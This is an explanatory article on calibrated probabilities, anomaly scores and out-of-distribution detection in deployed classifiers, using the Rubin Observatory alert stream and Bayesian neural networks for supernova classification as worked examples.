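# Calibrated Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Flagging in Deployed AI Systems When Data Change and Labels Are Scarce

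## What do calibration, anomaly scores and out-of-distribution flags mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays into healthy or diseased, or payments into honest or fraudulent. Developers train it on examples whose correct category, or label, is already known. Most classifiers attach a number to every answer, which users rely on to decide which answers to accept and which to check. This works well enough while the inputs resemble the training examples, but after deployment the inputs often change because cameras age, customers change their habits and engineers rewrite the software that supplies the data. In most applications, people find out the correct label for only a small share of cases.

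If a model gives many answers a probability of 0.7, such as 0.7 for "supernova", about 70% of them should be right. An anomaly score only ranks inputs by how unusual they are, so a score of 0.7 may belong to a rare input or a common one. Comparing the score with a threshold gives a yes-or-no flag, which is a guess about whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. All other inputs are in-distribution.

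### The astronomical alert stream

Astronomers have run such classifiers for years on streams of data that nobody could check by hand. The largest stream comes from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the whole southern sky every few nights. Rubin Observatory announced that its ten-year survey, the LSST, officially began on 30 June 2026. Software takes each new image and subtracts a template built from earlier images of the same patch of sky, so that only the changes remain. According to Rubin Observatory's *Alert packets* (2026), the trigger is a positive or negative detection of at least 5 sigma in the difference image, meaning a brightening or dimming at least five times the estimated noise. Each detection that passes some filtering produces an alert, a data packet with the new measurement, the object's record over the past 12 months and small cutouts of the new,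 template and difference images.

Rubin Observatory sent out its first 800,000 public alerts on the night of 24 February 2026 and expects the number to grow to as many as seven million a night. Graham, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *LSST Alerts*, trace an older figure of ten million, which still circulates, to a requirement that the data system handle 10,000 alerts per image and about 1,000 images a night. They roughly estimate that observations would produce about 10,500 alerts per image, of which only about 200 would be supernovae.

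Seven brokers receive the full stream. A broker is a service that classifies a telescope's alerts and passes on the interesting ones. According to Rubin Observatory, a broker first compares each alert with catalogues of known stars, galaxies and asteroids. Machine-learning models then predict what the source is from its brightness, whether it is brightening or fading, any motion and any nearby galaxy. Finally, filters let a supernova researcher receive likely supernovae and little else.

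One classifier filters detections before any broker receives an alert. Cosmic rays, misaligned images and faulty subtractions all leave marks that look like changes in the sky. These artefacts can outnumber real sources ten to one among raw detections, according to a draft paper on the alert pipeline (Rubin Observatory, 2026). The classifier, a neural network, therefore gives each detection a reliability score from 0 (artefact) to 1 (real). According to Rubin Observatory's *Filtering and Reliability Scoring*, the pipeline drops detections that score below 0.5.

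### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. A single alert can't show a frequency, so a calibration test groups alerts with similar probabilities and counts how many in each group belong to the predicted class. The table shows these counts for an invented classifier that gave each of 1,000 alerts a probability of being a supernova. The true identity of every alert is known.

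| Stated probability | Alerts | Mean stated probability | Supernovae | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 400 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 42 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 200 | 0.93 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.026 |

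A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the mean stated probability. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Here all five points fall below the diagonal, so the classifier overstates the chance of a supernova in every bin, most of all where it is most confident.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of alerts in each bin:

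ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of alerts in bin b, N the total, o_b the observed frequency and p_b the mean stated probability. The last column of the table adds up to 0.068, so the stated probabilities miss by about seven percentage points on average.

A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful or well calibrated. In the table, 330 of the 1,000 alerts are supernovae, so a program that answered 0.33 every time would have an ECE of zero but couldn't help anyone tell supernovae from other alerts. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because overstated and understated probabilities within a bin cancel. Chance produces gaps too, and these don't cancel across bins because the formula takes their absolute values. In the bin where 58 of 100 alerts were supernovae, the observed frequency has a standard error of about five points. If that bin held only ten alerts,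 a gap of 0.12 would be almost no evidence of miscalibration. When there are more than two categories, evaluators usually bin only the probability of the top-ranked one, so a classifier can pass the test even if its probabilities for rare categories are badly off.

A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability, as Rubin's reliability score shows. Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing* that the network's last step squeezes its output into that range "to provide a probabilistic interpretation". But they evaluate the score by purity (the share of selected detections that are real) and completeness (the share of real detections that are selected). On one set of artificial stars inserted into real images, the two measures were equal at a score of 0.907 for the first version of the model, 0.501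 for the second and 0.785 for the third, so a fixed cutoff selects a different sample with each version. These figures do not establish that detections with a score of 0.8 are real 80% of the time.

### How to grade an anomaly score

A reliability diagram cannot test an anomaly score, because the score does not estimate a frequency. Evaluators instead assess how well the score separates anomalies from ordinary inputs, mostly with two measures.

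The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary alerts exceed the threshold, the FPR is 5%. The FPR depends on both the score and the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers it but makes the detector miss more anomalies. For a stream of seven million alerts a night, nearly all of them ordinary, an FPR of 1% would mean close to 70,000 wrong flags each night.

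AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random ordinary input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary inputs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

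The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would turn 0.7 into 0.49 but leave the AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration. The AUROC also takes into account all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than an observatory's staff could handle. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly at the low false-positive rates needed for a large data stream.

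### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Only an object's own label can show whether the prediction for it is right. A probability of 0.9 does not guarantee that a particular prediction is right, because we should expect one in ten such predictions to be wrong.

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so a single outcome can't show whether a probability is calibrated. Checking calibration requires labels for many predictions, and the result holds for the kind of group those labels came from. A classifier can be calibrated over all alerts together but overstate its probabilities for faint objects and understate them for bright ones.

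Checking whether an input is unlike the training data requires no label, only a comparison with the training examples, but it does not show whether the prediction is right. The model may classify a strange object correctly by luck or resemblance, and a familiar object may still be ambiguous, like a faint smudge that could be either of two things. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model, but does not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed value for each, are meant to estimate the two separately.

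An ordinary classifier's score does not distinguish doubt about a borderline case from a problem with the input. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues found a cluster of detections with scores near 0.5 in the first version of the reliability model and near 0.3 in the next two. These detections came from images in which whole rows or columns of pixels had no valid values, but their scores could be mistaken for doubt about a borderline source.

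A stream of inputs can change as a whole while each input stays ordinary. Graham and colleagues estimated about 1,800 variable-star alerts per image in fields away from the Milky Way and about 28,800 in fields within it. The stream therefore changes drastically when the telescope moves from one to the other, even though every object in it may be familiar. But one bizarre alert among millions is not evidence that the rest have changed. The observatory's own decisions also alter the stream. It raised the cutoff on the reliability score from 0.1 to 0.5 on 24 February 2026 and replaced the model on 9 July. These changes would have caused jumps in the average score that had nothing to do with the sky.

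### Three ways for data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between training data and deployment data, and drift is shift that develops over time. An input x and its label y follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which factors as P(x) P(y | x) or as P(y) P(x | y). Each standard kind of shift corresponds to a change in one of these factors.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the relation P(y | x) between input and label stays the same. The training data for the first version of Rubin's reliability model contained no detections with negative flux, where an object is fainter in the new image than in the template. Their absence did not change whether such detections were real, but the model had no examples to learn from and scored every one of them below 0.5. The training data also lacked variable stars. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues report that, with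 a cutoff of 0.5, the model kept 93.5% of 5,988 detections of Solar System objects, 73.7% of 99 transients (sources that appear and fade, such as supernovae) and 3.5% of 316 variable stars. The rejected stars received low scores, as artefacts do, so the scores did not show that these stars were new to the model.

Label shift changes the class frequencies, P(y), but not the appearance of each class, P(x | y). For the second version, the team fine-tuned the model on 6,630 real detections and 6,548 artefacts, a nearly even split. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on such a set and then meets raw detections in which artefacts outnumber real sources ten to one. On the balanced set, a score of 0.7 meant odds of 7 to 3 in favour of "real". The new class frequencies divide those odds by ten, to 0.7 to 3, so the true probability is about 0.19. The model still distinguishes the classes equally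 well, so its AUROC would not change.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input should get a different label. It can happen without any change in the sky. When researchers insert artificial stars into images, they label every one as real, however faint, whereas human volunteers tend to label faint detections as artefacts. The second version of the model learned only from volunteers' labels and gave artificial stars lower scores at low signal-to-noise, which Acero-Cuellar and colleagues attribute to the volunteers' bias. Adding artificial stars to the third version's training data reduced the effect.

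Real changes often combine covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, but the distinction still matters when labels are few. Comparing old and new inputs can reveal covariate shift without any labels, and label shift often shows in the mix of predicted classes. Pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of inputs, so someone has to check the system's answers to find it.

### Why labels are scarce

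Checking answers costs money, and even quick checks can yield few usable labels. Rubin's reliability model needs only a verdict of real or artefact, which a volunteer can give at a glance. The team showed 242,391 detections to volunteers on the citizen-science site Zooniverse. By the time it trained the second version of the model, 3,750 people had taken part and 48,638 detections had verdicts stable enough to use. Only 8,236 of those were "real". After discarding most of the artefacts to balance the classes and setting some examples aside for tests, the team had 13,178 left for training.

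Identifying the kind of object behind an alert is far harder. The reliable label comes from a spectrum, the object's light spread out by wavelength, whose peaks and dips show which chemical elements are present. Rubin's camera records only brightness through coloured filters, so another telescope has to take the spectrum. Classifiers can work from brightness alone, but they cannot reach the certainty of a spectrum, according to *The DESI Transients Survey* (2026). So far only about 12% of the transients on the Transient Name Server, the public register of such discoveries, have a classification. *Automatically distinguishing Rubin transients from AGN using variability metrics* (2026) forecasts that the LSST will find some ten million supernovae over the decade, and that a few percent of all the objects it discovers will have spectra. In the months before the survey formally began, there were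 already millions of alerts, and astronomers used them to discover and follow up hundreds of transients, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026).

A supernova can be misclassified even from its spectrum. *How Low Can We Go?* (2026) notes that no one has systematically measured how clean and finely resolved a spectrum must be for accurate classification.

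Labels also arrive late or never. A lender waits months or years after approving a loan to learn whether the borrower defaults. A supernova typically stays visible for only a few months, and astronomers can't take its spectrum after it has faded.

The hardest problem is that labels exist only for cases that someone chose to check. The lender never learns how the applicants it turned away would have behaved. In the volunteers' data, almost 80% of the "real" labels belonged to Solar System objects, so they are a poor guide to performance on supernovae. Spectra are taken mostly of bright objects, because faint ones need large telescopes and long exposures. *The Via Project* (2026) puts the share of transients brighter than magnitude 22.5 at just 28.2%, and warns that several of the big planned spectroscopic programmes rely on relatively small telescopes. A reliability diagram based on spectra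 therefore describes mostly the bright minority, and a classifier could be well calibrated for those objects while badly overstating its probabilities for fainter ones.

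## How does a Bayesian neural network produce a probability and an uncertainty?

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many plausible sets of weights, and the spread of those predictions measures its uncertainty. The spread should be wide where the training data are consistent with several answers, as they may be for faint transients that rarely get a spectrum. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size, so every practical method approximates it. The methods differ in the computing resources they need and in what they leave out.

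### From one set of weights to many

A neural network passes its input through layers that multiply numbers by weights, add up the results and apply a simple nonlinear function. The last layer of a classifier produces a score z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If "supernova" scores 2 and "other" scores 0, the probability of a supernova is 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to make the probability of the known labels as high as possible, and produces one fixed value for each weight.

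An ordinary classifier uses one set of weights, although many others would fit the training data about as well and give different answers on other inputs. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a network that assigns an input far outside its training range to one class with probability 1, although the training data hardly constrain the scores there.

Bayesian inference keeps the alternatives. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w chosen before seeing any data, and updates it on the training data D with Bayes' theorem:

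p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, which gives most probability to weights that fit the data well and were plausible to begin with. The prediction for a new input x is then an average over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose there were only three possible networks, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they gave an alert a 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 chance, respectively, of being a supernova. The weighted average would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67.

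The denominator p(D) is the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over all possible sets of weights, and a real network has infinitely many. Trying just ten values for each of 100 weights would mean evaluating 10¹⁰⁰ networks, and modern networks have millions or billions of weights. Linear regression with Gaussian noise has an exact formula for this integral, but a neural network does not, because its layers are nonlinear. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing p(D) by drawing weights from the posterior in a long random walk. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes such methods as notoriously computationally demanding in practice.

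### The variational objective

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), such as a separate Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)]

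Here E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. The formula still contains the unknown posterior, but by Bayes' theorem log p(w | D) equals log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D). Substituting this and rearranging gives

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

The left-hand side does not depend on q. If the first two terms on the right rise by some amount, the last one must fall by the same amount. Maximising those two terms therefore moves q towards the posterior, and nobody has to compute either the posterior or p(D). Together they form the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

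ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

This objective is the fit to the data minus the divergence from the prior. The fit term adds up over all training examples, but the divergence is counted only once, so the data outweigh the prior more as examples accumulate. A weight that hardly affects the fit stays close to its prior distribution. If that weight matters for a new input, the predictions for that input will vary across samples of the weights.

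### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, maximise this bound with an algorithm they call Bayes by Backprop. Each weight has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε, with σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)) so that it stays positive.
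3. Run the network with these weights on a batch of training examples and estimate the ELBO.
4. Compute how the estimate changes with μ and ρ, and move both in the direction that raises it.

All the randomness comes from ε, which does not depend on μ or ρ, so backpropagation (the standard way of computing gradients in a network) works as usual.

The network has two parameters per weight instead of one, and every prediction takes one pass through the network for each set of weights drawn. When Daxberger and colleagues timed several methods, variational networks of this kind took two to five times as long as an ordinary network.

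### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each step, which discourages the network from depending on any one unit. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network T times and treat the T outputs as samples. They justify this by arguing that dropout training in effect fits a variational distribution q to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process (a probabilistic model of functions). Under q, random columns of the weight matrices are zero.

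Training takes no more computation than usual, and the method works on any network that already uses dropout. Each prediction takes T passes, which can run in parallel. With T = 50, Rubin's seven million alerts a night would require 350 million passes.

In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them extrapolate. Far from the data, the ordinary network predicted a senseless value with confidence. With dropout left on, the prediction was still senseless, but the samples varied enough to show that it was unreliable.

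Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, which is hard to reconcile with a dropout rate that was not tuned on those data. They find it more plausible to see dropout as an average over many networks that share weights.

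### Deep ensembles

Their own method trains several networks of the same design, five by default, and averages their predicted probabilities, without using a distribution over weights. Each network is trained on the whole training set, and only the random starting weights and the order of the examples differ. Training each network on its own random resample of the data gave worse results, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

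An ensemble of M networks needs M times as much training and memory as a single network, and M passes per prediction, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025).

Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented it as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one set of weights is right and averages over the possibilities only because the data cannot yet identify it, whereas an ensemble combines models to get a better one. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that a deep ensemble also collapses towards a single answer as the data accumulate. Since the ensemble's members settle in different regions of weight space, it may approximate the predictive integral better than a method that explores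 only one region.

*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023) derives ensembles and variational inference from a single optimisation problem. According to the summary by Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025), it concludes that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train jointly with an explicit reward for diversity.

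Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by letting the data determine both the prior and q. The prior can then equal q, which makes the KL penalty in the ELBO zero, and the bound is highest when q puts all its probability on weights that fit the training data as well as possible. A deep ensemble does this if every member reaches the best possible fit. Since all its members then fit equally well, applying Bayes' theorem leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior.

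The proof is sound under its assumptions, but a prior that the data cannot change does little of what a prior is meant to do, and the paper concedes that this one may be too strong. The proof does not contradict the 2023 result, which holds the prior fixed. Researchers still dispute whether a prior fitted to the data counts as a prior, and Blundell and colleagues noted in 2015 that this was much debated. The answer matters little to someone running a classifier, because neither label guarantees calibration. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also cite experiments by Abe and colleagues in which a single larger network that matched an ensemble's accuracy also matched its uncertainty estimates. If that holds generally, ensembles do well mostly because they are more accurate.

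### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has already finished training. Near the trained weights w*, the training loss looks roughly like a bowl. If the loss includes the usual penalty on large weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, then the bottom of the bowl is a peak of the posterior. The slope there is zero, so the leading terms of the expansion are

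L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Since the posterior is proportional to exp(−L), it is approximately a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. With a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. The data pin down a weight in a steep bowl and leave it loose in a shallow one.

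The Hessian H is hard to use because it has 10¹² entries for a network with a million weights. Users can keep only the diagonal, split the matrix into small factors layer by layer, or apply the method to the last layer alone. Daxberger and colleagues recommend the last-layer option as the default for networks that are already trained.

To make a prediction, the method carries the uncertainty in the weights through to the scores. For two classes, a score with mean m and variance v gives a probability of roughly

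σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

A score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 with no variance and 0.77 with a variance of 25. The predicted class stays the same, but the confidence drops.

Daxberger and colleagues measured negligible computational overhead in training and prediction. On images unlike its training set, their ordinary network gave its top class an average probability of 76%, and the default Laplace version reduced this to 69%. But the AUROC for distinguishing these images from ones like the training set barely changed, from 0.921 to 0.922.

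### Variational Bayesian last layers

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, also restrict the distribution to the last layer, but they learn it during training. The rest of the network has fixed weights and turns each input into a list of features φ. When the output is a number, the last layer multiplies φ by weights with mean w̄ and covariance S, and adds noise with variance Σ. The prediction is a Gaussian:

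mean = w̄ᵀφ, variance = φᵀSφ + Σ

The term φᵀSφ is the epistemic part and Σ the aleatoric part. The training objective can also be computed exactly, without random sampling. For each example it contains the ordinary fit of the mean prediction minus φᵀSφ / 2Σ, which penalizes uncertainty about the weights in the directions that the training features cover. In other directions the prior keeps S wide. For classification the softmax prevents an exact average, so the method uses a looser lower bound.

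With a Bayesian last layer, a prediction takes one pass through the network, plus a calculation that grows at most with the number of classes times the square of the number of features. With ten classes and 1,000 features, that is about ten million operations. Engineers can train the layer together with the network or add it afterwards. D3M, a method for monitoring deployed models, uses this kind of layer.

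Harrison and colleagues compared all these methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes, respectively. The last two columns of the table give their figures for expected calibration error (ECE).

| Method | Training | One prediction | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | One run | One pass | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| Bayes by Backprop | One slower run, twice the parameters | One pass per sample | 0.033 | 0.127 |
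| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | T passes | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Deep ensemble | M runs | M passes | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Last-layer Laplace | One run, then the curvature | About one pass | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| Variational last layer | One run | About one pass | 0.022 | 0.040 |

Last-layer Laplace has the lowest error on CIFAR-10 but the highest on CIFAR-100, where its error is twice that of the ordinary network. The method is sensitive to the variance of the prior, so poor tuning might explain the CIFAR-100 result. Bayes by Backprop, which follows the variational derivation most closely, does slightly worse than the ordinary network on both datasets. The calibration of a Bayesian method therefore still needs to be checked on labelled data similar to what the system will receive.

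### From samples to a probability and an uncertainty

Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and deep ensembles all give M probability distributions for an input, one for each set of weights. A Laplace approximation or a Bayesian last layer can do the same by drawing weights from its Gaussian. The average of the M distributions is the predicted probability, and the standard deviation of a class's probability across them shows how much they disagree about that class.

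Entropy measures how undecided a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two classes, entropy runs from 0, when one class is certain, to 0.693, when both have a probability of 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) uses this scale for galaxies seen by radio telescopes. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average distribution, and it splits into two parts, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains:

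entropy of the average = average entropy of the samples + mutual information

The average entropy of the sampled predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty. The rest of the total entropy is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the amount we would expect to learn about the label from knowing the correct weights.

Suppose alert A gets a probability of 0.5 from every sample, and alert B gets 0.99 from half the samples and 0.01 from the rest.

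| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.49 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the samples | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 |

An astronomer who saw only the mean or the predictive entropy could not tell A from B. For A, all the plausible networks predict that the classes are about equally likely, as they might for a faint smudge. For B, each network is nearly certain, but their predictions conflict, so labels for similar objects could resolve the disagreement. An ordinary classifier has only one set of weights, so its mutual information is zero for every input.

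Variance gives a similar split. Total variance is the average variance within the samples plus the variance between them. For a yes-or-no label with a mean of 0.5, the total is 0.25. For A, all of this is within the samples. For B, about 0.01 is within them and 0.24 is between them. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses variances to approximate mutual information and attribute it to individual classes. The approximation comes from expanding the entropy to second order around the mean. Each class contributes half the variance of its probability across samples, divided by its mean probability, and these contributions are added together. The result is accurate when the samples disagree mildly. If half the samples give 0.6 and half give 0.4, both the approximation and the exact value are about 0.020. For input B, where the samples disagree strongly, the approximation gives 0.48 instead of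 0.637.

A small sample of networks can miss a disagreement. If five networks are independent draws from a posterior that splits evenly, as for input B, all five will agree one time in 16. Their mean prediction is then 0.99 or 0.01, and the estimated mutual information is zero.

### What the prior and the approximation leave out

According to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), the average entropy of the samples' predictions is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the right weights. This assumes that some setting of the weights is right. If none is, all the samples may make the same mistake. For example, if every sample gives an alert a probability of 0.99, the entropy is low and the mutual information is zero, even if the prediction is wrong.

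A prior over weights represents only part of our uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse, 2020), a chapter for astronomers and cosmologists, lists the network's design, its training method and the choice of training data among the sources of error. A posterior over the weights of one design leaves out uncertainty about the design itself. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that even exact Bayesian averaging may not be robust when the model is wrong and the data shift.

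The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, chosen for convenience. It is hard to say what this prior implies about supernovae or any other question a user might have. Tuning the prior on the data worsened performance for Blundell and colleagues, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report clear improvements in several later methods. Harrison and colleagues note that changing the weight of the KL penalty sometimes improves predictions. The derivation fixes that weight at one, so in those cases either the model or the approximation must be inaccurate.

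Approximations also tend to make the posterior too narrow. The KL divergence in the variational objective averages over q, so it heavily penalises q for covering regions where the posterior has no probability, but not for missing regions where it has some. For example, if two weights have a Gaussian posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the best q that treats them as independent gives each only 19% of its true variance. The Laplace approximation has a similar weakness, since it describes only one peak of the posterior.

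### Large models

For a network with a billion weights, Bayes by Backprop needs two billion parameters, an ensemble of five needs five billion, and a full Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* describes ensembles as the practical standard for large models where Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference are infeasible, but many users cannot train a large model five times.

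Methods that work on an already trained network need less computation. *laplax* (2025), an open-source package, adds Laplace approximations to networks written in JAX, a numerical computing library, so researchers don't have to program the Hessian themselves. This makes the method easier to use but doesn't show that it improves calibration. Daxberger and colleagues found some evidence that it does when they applied last-layer Laplace to large pre-trained image and text classifiers. On data from new hospitals, regions or users, the resulting models were much better calibrated than the original networks and about as well calibrated as ensembles.

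Harrison and colleagues also attached their Bayesian last layer to OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They left the model unchanged, used its internal representations of film reviews as features, and trained only a small classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With few training reviews, the Bayesian versions had a clearly lower calibration error than an ordinary classifier on the same features. The test covered uncertainty about the label of a given text, but not about text that the model writes.

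*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) argues that Bayesian last layers capture uncertainty only in the final linear step, restrict the scores to a Gaussian distribution, which has no skew or heavy tails, and cannot properly forecast uncertainty when data are sparse. The result on film reviews does not contradict this, because Harrison and colleagues compared their layer with a classifier that had no distribution over its weights. A Bayesian last layer can improve on such a classifier and still understate the uncertainty, particularly if the fixed part of the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one.

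## How well did Bayesian networks work on supernova light curves?

On simulated supernovae, two kinds of Bayesian network were about as accurate as an ordinary network, and in one of two studies they were better calibrated. Their uncertainty usually rose on curves that were not supernovae, but in some tests it fell. With 50 samples per prediction, they took 30 to 90 times as long as an ordinary network. Astronomers now run the same software on real surveys, but they rely mainly on ordinary networks or ensembles of them.

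### The task and the simulated data

Astronomers use type Ia supernovae to measure distances because these explosions all reach a similar peak brightness. Other types, mostly the collapsing cores of massive stars, would distort the measurements. Without a spectrum, astronomers must tell the types apart from the light curve, which is the object's brightness over time in several colour filters. *SuperNNova* (Möller and de Boissière, 2019) introduced an open-source program that estimates the probability that a light curve belongs to a type Ia supernova.

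They trained and tested it on simulated light curves that imitate those from the Dark Energy Survey (DES), which used a telescope in Chile. The dataset contained 912,691 type Ia supernovae and the same number of other types. They used 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Every simulated curve comes with its correct label, so calibration is easy to measure.

SuperNNova is a recurrent network, so it reads the light curve one night at a time and updates an internal state after each. It can therefore give a probability before the light curve is complete. Each night's input is the brightness and its error in four filters, the time since the last observation, and a code for which filters the telescope used. The ordinary version correctly classified 96.9% of complete curves and 86.4% of curves that stopped two days before peak brightness.

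One Bayesian version uses Monte Carlo dropout, and the other uses Bayes by Backprop. For each prediction, the dropout version keeps the same units off for the whole light curve. Both versions make 50 predictions per curve and use the standard deviation of the 50 probabilities as the uncertainty. Both were 96.9% accurate, the same as the ordinary network.

As expected, training on more data reduced epistemic uncertainty. Networks trained on 43% of the data had average standard deviations 0.005 and 0.007 higher than networks trained on all of it. But dropout gave standard deviations twice as large as Bayes by Backprop did on the same curves. A standard deviation of 0.05 therefore means something different for each method, and users would have to choose separate cutoffs.

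### Calibration

To measure calibration, Möller and de Boissière sorted the predictions into ten bins, drew a reliability diagram and squared the curve's deviations from the diagonal. This gave 0.006 ± 0.001 for the ordinary network, 0.004 ± 0.002 for dropout and 0.0005 ± 0.0004 for Bayes by Backprop (± one standard deviation over five training runs). The ranges for dropout and the ordinary network overlap, so only Bayes by Backprop was clearly better than the ordinary network.

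These figures are not expected calibration errors. The paper does not state whether they are sums or averages of the squared gaps over the bins. If they are sums, 0.006 corresponds to a typical gap of 2.4 percentage points per bin and 0.0005 to 0.7 points. If they are averages, the typical gaps are 7.7 and 2.2 points.

The comparison also favours the Bayesian versions because their diagrams count all 50 predictions for each curve separately, whereas the ordinary network has only one. Möller and de Boissière report that counting the predictions separately gave better calibration than using one per curve, and they take this as evidence that their spread is meaningful. But someone who runs the classifier needs one probability per object, usually the median or mean of the 50, and the published figures do not show how well calibrated that probability was.

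Möller and de Boissière (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for classification tasks in the Rubin big data era*, repeated the test on newer DES simulations and defined the probability as the mean of the 50 samples. All three networks were close to perfectly calibrated, but among objects given a low probability of being type Ia, more were type Ia than predicted. This deviation was most noticeable with Bayes by Backprop, which had the best calibration in 2019, but the paper gives no figure for its size.

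An excess at low probabilities matters little to an astronomer who keeps every supernova with a probability above 0.5. It matters more in an analysis that weights each supernova by its probability, because some type Ia supernovae then count for too little. Both studies measured calibration on simulated supernovae much like the training examples, so neither shows how well calibrated the networks are on real supernovae.

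### Curves that were not supernovae

In 2019, Möller and de Boissière also gave the networks four kinds of artificial curve absent from the training data: supernova curves reversed in time, supernova curves with their points shuffled, random brightness values, and sine waves. The networks rarely classified them as type Ia. With dropout, they did so for 4.8% of reversed curves, 4.1% of shuffled ones and 5.9% of sine waves. With Bayes by Backprop, they did so for less than 3% of each kind.

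A network with two classes must put every input into one of them, and it put most of the artificial curves in the same class as ordinary core-collapse supernovae. This helps to keep a sample of type Ia supernovae clean, but it does not flag the artificial curves as strange. To tell them apart from the core-collapse supernovae, an astronomer would need the network's uncertainty about them to be high.

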